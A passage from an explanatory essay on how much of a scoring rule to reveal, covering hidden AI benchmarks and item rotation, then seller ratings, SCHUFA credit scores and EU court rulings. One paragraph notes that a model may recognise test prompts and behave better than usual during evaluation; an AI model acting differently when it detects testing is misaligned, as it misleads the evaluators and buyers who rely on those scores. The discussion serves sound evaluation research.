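That is too strong a conclusion to draw from 13 teams, since the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. There are also only eleven scenarios. An agent that can handle half of all such scenarios will typically succeed on four to seven of them, so two tests this short may rank teams differently even if they measure the same thing. The result supports longer tests more than it supports hidden ones.

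Planning scores fell by an average of 11 points between the public and hidden scenarios, while execution scores fell by only 1.4. Some of the planning drop was probably due to lucky public scores, because the organisers had chosen each team's best public result.

The contest also had a mistake in its scoring rule. The public score was meant to make up 60% of each track's total, the hidden score 30%, and a measure of how closely the answers matched in meaning 10%. But the first two ran from 0 to 100 and the third from 0 to 1, so the third added at most 0.05 points. On the right scale, the third would have swapped the top two teams. Keeping the scenarios secret did not prevent this mistake, but a participant might well have spotted it if the organisers had published the formula with a worked example before the contest.

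### Publishing items after use

A scorer that plans to retire its test items can publish them afterwards so that people can check the questions and the marking. Developers gain little from the old items if the scorer never reuses them. PeerBench and the LLM Olympiad both publish retired items, but they replace them in different ways.

| | PeerBench | LLM Olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, in rounds | An occasional event |
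| Replacement | A fixed share of items each round | Everything |
| What developers know beforehand | The design and scoring formulas | The rules and scoring policy, but not even the types of task |
| Models | Developers can submit new models as they go | Developers commit to a model before the tasks come out |
| Publication | Retired items, when they no longer count | Tasks, scoring code and test software, after the results |
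| Comparing results over time | Adjusting scores between rounds | Each event stands alone |

PeerBench replaces some of its items each round to limit how much any one item can reveal. If it replaces a quarter of them each time, no item lasts longer than four rounds. A developer that gets 20 scores a round would then receive at most 80 scores involving the same item. Wohnig and colleagues also suggest gradually reducing the weight of old results, so that a model can't keep a high rank based on a test that has since changed.

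Score leakage isn't a problem for the LLM Olympiad, because developers commit to their models before they receive any scores. That also stops them from testing 27 variants and publishing the best, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. Cruz and Aji want the organisers to run every model with the same software and settings, and to publish a fingerprint of the sealed tasks in advance. If someone found a scoring error, the organisers would disclose it, fix it and rescore every model. Task writers could not enter models in the same event.

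The Olympiad is only a proposal so far. It would give buyers a reliable comparison on one date, but they would have to wait for the next event to see how a model released a week later compares. PeerBench suits buyers who need an up-to-date ranking better. Both designs have trouble with models that developers won't hand over. The Olympiad would let these developers promise not to change the version they serve over the internet, which is difficult to verify.

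Publishing old items can reveal mistakes that matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original GSM8K, but on a corrected version that Cruz and Aji describe, Llama made eight times as many as Claude. Faulty items had hidden this difference, and people found the faults because the test was public.

Cioppa and colleagues argue that some items should never be published. An independent body would keep these "golden samples" secret even after the evaluation. Developers couldn't study them to learn what the next items will look like, so the samples would stay useful for longer. But neither developers nor the public could check them for errors. A scorer could publish most of its retired items and keep a small golden set to link one year's scores with the next. It would need outside auditors to check that set, because an error in it would affect every later comparison.

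### When hidden tests lead developers to improve

Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Strategic Evaluation* that a hidden test, besides helping to prevent cheating, can lead developers to improve in areas that the scorer doesn't know how to test.

Suppose ten kinds of hazard matter equally, but the scorer has prompts for only six. If it publishes the list, a developer that cares only about its score will work on those six and ignore the rest. If the scorer keeps the list secret and tests a few kinds at random, a developer that thinks all ten might come up will work on all ten, so its models also become safer in the four areas that aren't tested.

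Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result for society unless it covers everything that matters. With a single hidden task drawn at random, the loss is at most proportional to the gap between what the developer expects to be tested and what matters. Secrecy therefore works only if developers have a good idea of what matters and believe the scorer might test it. A developer that expects only prompts about weapons will prepare only for those, even if the test is secret.

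The effect wears off as developers see more of the test. Suppose N tasks matter and the developer has seen m of them so far, counting repeats. Truong and colleagues find that the bound on the loss grows with

m / (m + N).

If 400 tasks matter, the bound reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds when each round shows 4 tasks, and after 13 rounds when each shows 32. But a 4-task test has nearly three times the random error of a 32-task test, so a scorer that reveals fewer tasks per round also gives buyers a less reliable ranking.

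Replacing old items with new ones of the same kind doesn't fix this. After enough rounds, the developer notices that four kinds of hazard never come up. The scorer has to find out what the test is missing, for instance from reports of harm in real use, and add it. In simulations based on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the loss kept growing if the scorer never did this, but rose at first and then fell if it did. Results were worst when the scorer revealed many tasks and updated the test slowly.

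These results assume that training for a task always makes a model better at it, so they leave out gaming such as automatic replies. They also assume that the scorer acts in the public interest and that developers respond rationally to their beliefs. The advice to keep looking for gaps seems sound even without these assumptions, but scorers may be slow to follow it. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, Stanford's public benchmark, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds every year.

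### Deciding when to replace items

When to replace an item depends more on how much developers have learned about it than on its age. A three-year-old test that no developer has seen may still work as well as a new one, while a test that the scorer has sent to 20 developers in a month may not.

The square-root formula gives a rough limit on how many exact scores a scorer can give each developer before replacing the test items. Keeping the gain from the random-answer attack below 2 percentage points would limit the scorer to about four scores per developer with 1,000 yes-or-no items, or about 47 with 12,000. Few developers would attempt this attack, so these limits are probably too strict for ordinary use, and the Ladder would allow many more submissions. But the limits suggest that a larger test can make up for its extra cost by needing replacement less often.

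Once test prompts have been on a developer's servers, the scorer can't see whether anyone kept them. The scorer could keep a smaller set of prompts fully private for occasional comparisons, and replace the routine prompts if a model does much worse on the private ones.

A scorer can replace every item and still be fooled by a model that recognises a test and behaves better than usual. Angulo and colleagues leave this out of their five kinds of contamination because the model doesn't learn any answers. It only has to detect that the prompts look artificial or arrive in an unusual way. MLCommons hopes to get more natural prompts by recruiting a wider range of writers. But thousands of harmful requests from an ordinary account would set off a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons sends them through channels that providers have approved in advance. Providers can therefore identify the test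 requests and could treat them differently. MLCommons could check for this by sending a few dozen of the same prompts from ordinary accounts and comparing the responses.

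## Telling people part of the rule

A marketplace that scores sellers on all their ordinary business has no test items to rotate, so it can keep something from them only by withholding part of the scoring rule. It could name the indicators but not the weights, publish the weights but not the cutoff for a badge, explain each seller's score to her alone, or publish everything except the checks that catch cheats. These options differ a lot in what a seller can contest, but less in how easily she can game her score.

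### Indicators without weights

Suppose the marketplace tells sellers only that it counts completed jobs, ratings and messages answered within an hour. The seller with 80 points can complain that a clerk recorded five finished jobs as abandoned, and that half of her messages were advertisements. But she can't tell that the first problem lowered her score by 2.5 points and the second by 8, so she doesn't know which is worth pursuing. She can still raise her score by installing automatic replies, because she knows that fast replies count.

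Hiding the weights makes more sense when every indicator takes real work. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the exam would cover. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) turns this idea into a model of someone who divides her effort between two tasks. The model assumes that only she knows which task is easier for her, that she dislikes risk, and that the scorer wants both tasks done reasonably well.

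If the scorer publishes equal weights for two tasks, the person being scored puts all her effort into the easier one, even if the difference in difficulty is tiny. The scorer can instead announce two possible sets of weights and toss a coin to choose between them once the work is done. The person being scored then spreads her effort across both tasks, because she would do badly if she neglected one and the coin favoured it.

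For example, suppose a seller can work on finishing more jobs or on pleasing customers, and one of these takes her 25% more effort. The coin decides which result earns 6 points of reward per unit and which earns 3. Write a for her effort on the easier task, b for her effort on the harder one, λ = 1.25 for the difference in difficulty, β = 6 for the heavier weight and k = ½ for the lighter weight as a share of the heavier. Her dislike of risk is r = 0.5, which means that she would pay 0.24 points to avoid a coin toss for 1 point either way. The model gives

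a + λb = β(1 + k) / (1 + λ) = 4

a − b = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − λk)] / [rβ(1 − k)] = 0.46.

The first equation determines her total effort, and the second determines how unevenly she divides it. The table compares the result with three alternatives, ignoring measurement error.

| Rule | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights of 4.5 each | 4.50 | 0 |
| Coin toss between 6 and 3 | 2.03 | 1.57 |
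| The same toss, for a seller who minds risk a tenth as much | 4.06 | 0 |
| Public rule: 6 for the weaker result, 3 for the stronger | 1.78 | 1.78 |

The seller here would give up only 0.12 points, out of an average reward of about 16, to avoid the coin toss. But uneven weights also average out measurement errors less well, and a scorer that wants to keep its sellers has to compensate them for both kinds of risk.

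Ederer and colleagues prove that the coin toss does worse than some public rule if any of their three assumptions fails. If the scorer knows which task a seller finds harder, it can pay her 25% more for that one. If it doesn't know, letting sellers choose between public rules won't solve the problem, because they will choose the one that pays most for what they find easy. A seller who hardly minds risk ignores the coin, as in the third row. So does any seller for whom the harder task takes at least twice as much effort as the easier one, if the heavier weight is only twice the lighter.

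If the scorer cares enough about balance, the coin toss beats the best public scheme when the two tasks are almost equally hard, when the seller strongly dislikes risk and the measurements are precise, or when the measurement errors are very small or nearly the same for both tasks. In these cases the scorer does almost as well as if it knew which task each seller found easier.

However, "best public scheme" here covers only rules that add up weighted results. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated public rule could do better than the coin toss, but they consider such rules hard to describe and understand. The rule in the last row of the table is a counterexample, since most sellers could understand that their weaker result counts double. This rule also follows from an earlier version of the article, in which they found that the scorer does at least as well if it picks the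 weights after seeing the results. A scorer that wants to pay as little as possible will always put the heavier weight on the weaker result, so it could just as well announce this beforehand.

The model also counts all effort as useful. A seller who doesn't know how much replies count has as much reason to work on that indicator as on any other, and she will use software to do it. Hidden weights can therefore lead sellers to game more indicators as well as work on more of them. The weights also have to keep changing, because a seller could work out fixed ones by changing one thing at a time. If she then loses a badge because of the coin toss, correcting her records won't get it back. She would still know more than Rahman's freelancers, who couldn't tell what counted.

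### Weights without thresholds

The marketplace could instead publish its whole formula but not the score at which it starts recommending sellers to buyers. The seller could then prove that her score should be 82.5 once the clerk's mistake is corrected, but not that the extra 2.5 points would have earned her a recommendation. She could still gain 12 points from automatic replies, and the hidden cutoff would only make it harder for her to know when she has enough points.

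German borrowers are in a similar position. SCHUFA publishes the points for each of its twelve criteria and the boundaries between its classes. Fiedler lists up to 264 points for having no payment failures, up to 94 for staying at the same address for 20 years and 38 for having passed an identity check. A score of 776 or more is in the top class, "excellent". But banks decide who gets a loan, and Vogt (2026), in *SCHUFA-Geheimnis gelüftet*, explains that they apply their own rules and use additional data. A borrower with 750 points and no identity check can work out that passing one would raise her score to 788, which is excellent, but not whether her bank would lend to her at either score.

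The price of opacity compares a hidden rule with a public one. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies rules that are partly revealed. In its model, everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely the scorer is to be using each possible rule. The scorer can rule out some of these rules, but not the one it actually uses. People then update their beliefs and change their records if the better chance of passing is worth the effort.

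One of their examples, rescaled to 100 points, shows how partial disclosure can be better than full disclosure or full secrecy. A marketplace gives a badge to sellers whose record reaches 75. Sellers with a true record of 65 or more deserve it, and any increase beyond the true record is gaming. The badge is worth as much to a seller as the effort of adding 50 points. Sellers think there is a 20% chance that the cutoff is 55, a 10% chance that it is 75 and a 70% chance that it is 85.

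| What the marketplace reveals | Seller with a true record of 50 | Seller with a true record of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Goes to 85 and wrongly passes | Goes to 85 and passes |
| The cutoff is 75 | Goes to 75 and wrongly passes | Goes to 75 and passes |
| The cutoff is not 85 | Goes to 55 and fails | Goes to 75 and passes |

Once the marketplace rules out 85, sellers think a cutoff of 55 is twice as likely as 75. The weaker seller can add 5 points for what she believes is a two-thirds chance of the badge. The effort uses up a tenth of the badge's value, so she expects to keep 0.57 of that value on average. Going to 75 would make the badge certain but use up half its value, leaving 0.50. The better seller is already above 55 and needs only 5 more points to be sure of the badge, so she adds them.

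The hint also works if there are sellers at every level in between. I calculate from the model that all sellers with a true record above about 58 would get the badge, compared with those above 35 if the marketplace said nothing and those above 25 if it published the cutoff.

But the marketplace has to know what sellers believe. If the weaker seller thought the chance of a cutoff at 55 was below 60% after the hint, she would go to 75 and the hint would achieve no more than full disclosure. The marketplace also exploits her by telling her something true that it expects her to misinterpret, so that she wastes her effort. Sellers who stop at 55 and fail will soon tell others, so the trick probably won't work for long, and a scorer that wants people's trust has good reason not to try it.

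Cohen and colleagues prove two more general results for records that consist of a single number, where the cutoff is at least as strict as the true standard. Publishing the cutoff minimizes the number of deserving people who fail, whatever people believe. Saying nothing lets at most as many undeserving people pass as publishing does. A scorer should therefore publish if it mainly worries about rejecting good sellers, and should prefer silence to full disclosure if it mainly worries about recommending bad ones, though a partial hint may be better still.

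Finding the best hint is NP-hard when people may hold any beliefs about the rule, even if each record is a single number. This means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. If people consider all the rules on a list equally likely, the scorer can find the best hint in time that grows with the cube of the number of rules.

People can also have trouble working out how to respond. In the worst case, even with only two features in a person's record, the number of combinations she has to check grows about as fast as the number of ways to pick half of the possible rules, which is 184,756 for 20 rules. Responding is much easier when the rules are weighted sums of a few features. These results cast doubt on the assumption that people respond perfectly to a complicated hint, so a scorer that relies on such a hint may mispredict their responses.

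### Reasons for one person's score

The marketplace could keep its formula private and explain only the seller's own result. It might tell her that with 65 quick replies instead of 40, her score would have been 85. She can use this to dispute the count or to game it. She can also work out that replies have a weight of 20, because 25 more of them add 5 points. One such explanation for each indicator would reveal this formula, but not a formula with hundreds of variables. Individual explanations therefore suit companies that treat complex formulas as trade secrets.

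European law now requires something like this for many credit scores. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and it entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a woman whom a lender had refused a loan. The German credit agency SCHUFA disclosed her score to her and outlined its method, but it withheld the elements of the calculation and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied information.

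The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score to the woman, and the bank generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA reached it.

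The ruling also means that such scoring is forbidden unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law that allows it with suitable safeguards. The law firm Michalsons explains that the Court sent the case back to the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provides a valid exception.

The CJEU addressed how much a scorer has to explain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that lead to the same value. To let her check this,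 the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list other scores from the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. A complex formula is not enough by itself, and the company doesn't necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed her result. The seller's explanation, that answering 65 messages would have brought her to 85, does this.

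The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person can see. This goes further than disclosure to an auditor, because the authority can pass on part of the information to the person who received the score.

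A seller who trades under her own name might be able to use these rights if a low score automatically caused her to lose most of her business. A company or the developer of an AI model could not, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns someone down to give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. But the official commentary allows it to write "length of residence" without explaining how this counted against her. By that standard, the marketplace could give its seller "speed of replies" as a reason without further explanation.

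SCHUFA went beyond giving individual reasons when it published its new formula in March 2026. *Neuer Schufa-Score ab 17. März 2026* attributes this partly to pressure from the Court's rulings. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, said that consumers and companies would see the same score for the first time. But companies have until the end of 2028 to switch, according to Fiedler, and can keep using the old scores for their industry until they do.

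SCHUFA also faces criticism over the other data it supplies. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung accused it of a new lack of transparency, as dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports. The headline of ntv's *Bericht* (2026) refers to "invisible" credit scores. Companies can request additional credit data, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), but SCHUFA rejects the criticism. If a lender relies on such data, a borrower could calculate her public score correctly and still not know why the lender refused her. In October, Germany's Federal Court of Justice was hearing a case about the SCHUFA score, as Hartmann's *Schufa* (2026) reports.

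### Everything except the checks for manipulation

The marketplace could publish its indicators, weights and cutoff, and keep secret only how it detects cheating. The seller could then contest nearly everything that went into her score. Automatic replies would still earn her 12 points, because they break no rule and a fraud check wouldn't catch them. Secrecy would protect against tricks such as sham orders. If sellers knew that the marketplace looks for buyers who share an address, they would ask friends at different addresses to place the orders.

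The usual defence of this exception is that the checks catch fraud and do not define merit, so an honest seller doesn't need to know how the marketplace spots sham orders. That is convincing as long as the checks affect only cheats, but they will sometimes flag honest sellers too. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sellers place sham orders, and a check flags 16 of them along with 2% of the honest sellers. About 20 honest sellers are then flagged, which is more than half of the total.

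Suppose the seller with 80 points is one of them. Thirty of her 100 jobs were for tenants of one office building, who all gave the same address. She finished all 30 and got five stars each time. If the marketplace discards those jobs as suspicious, it will count 60 completed jobs out of 70 and a mean rating of 4.29, and her score will fall to 76.6. Having many customers at one address then lowers her score by 3.4 points, just as if the formula had included it as a negative indicator, so for her the check is part of the scoring rule even if the marketplace calls it something else.

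A public formula also makes a secret check easier to notice. The seller can calculate that she should have 80 points, so she knows the marketplace has left something out. A cheat can do the same calculation and work out which sham orders failed. The marketplace could make this harder by removing suspicious orders in monthly batches, but an honest seller would then discover a mistake later.

The CJEU dealt with a similar mismatch in the Austrian case. The score Dun & Bradstreet gave the woman suggested good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal apparently found the opposite. The Court said the company had to explain any such difference. A seller whose actual score differs from the published formula's result could make a similar argument. But the Court wasn't considering fraud checks, and the preamble to the GDPR says that laws may authorise automated decisions to monitor fraud. Even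 then, it calls for safeguards such as human intervention and a chance to challenge the decision.

SCHUFA lists an identity check alongside its other scoring criteria. Honest people who haven't had their identity verified miss out on 38 points, but they can see this in the published list and get verified. An impostor who reads the list learns only that he would have to pass the check.

A marketplace can't be this open about how it finds sham orders, but it can still publish what counts as a sham order, what the penalty is and how often its checks are wrong. It can use the secret signals only to decide whom to investigate, and have a person apply the public definition before anyone's score changes. In the example, staff would have to review about 36 sellers. If they judged correctly, the 20 honest ones would keep their scores and never need to know which signal had caused suspicion. A seller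 whom staff misjudged could appeal by showing that the tenants were real customers.

Manual review becomes impractical when a check flags most of the data, as Xiong and colleagues' check did in the registry of feedback on AI agents. If a service drops every flagged reviewer, its choice of whom to drop affects an agent's score more than how it averages the rest. An owner who knows only the averaging formula therefore knows very little about how the agent's score was determined.
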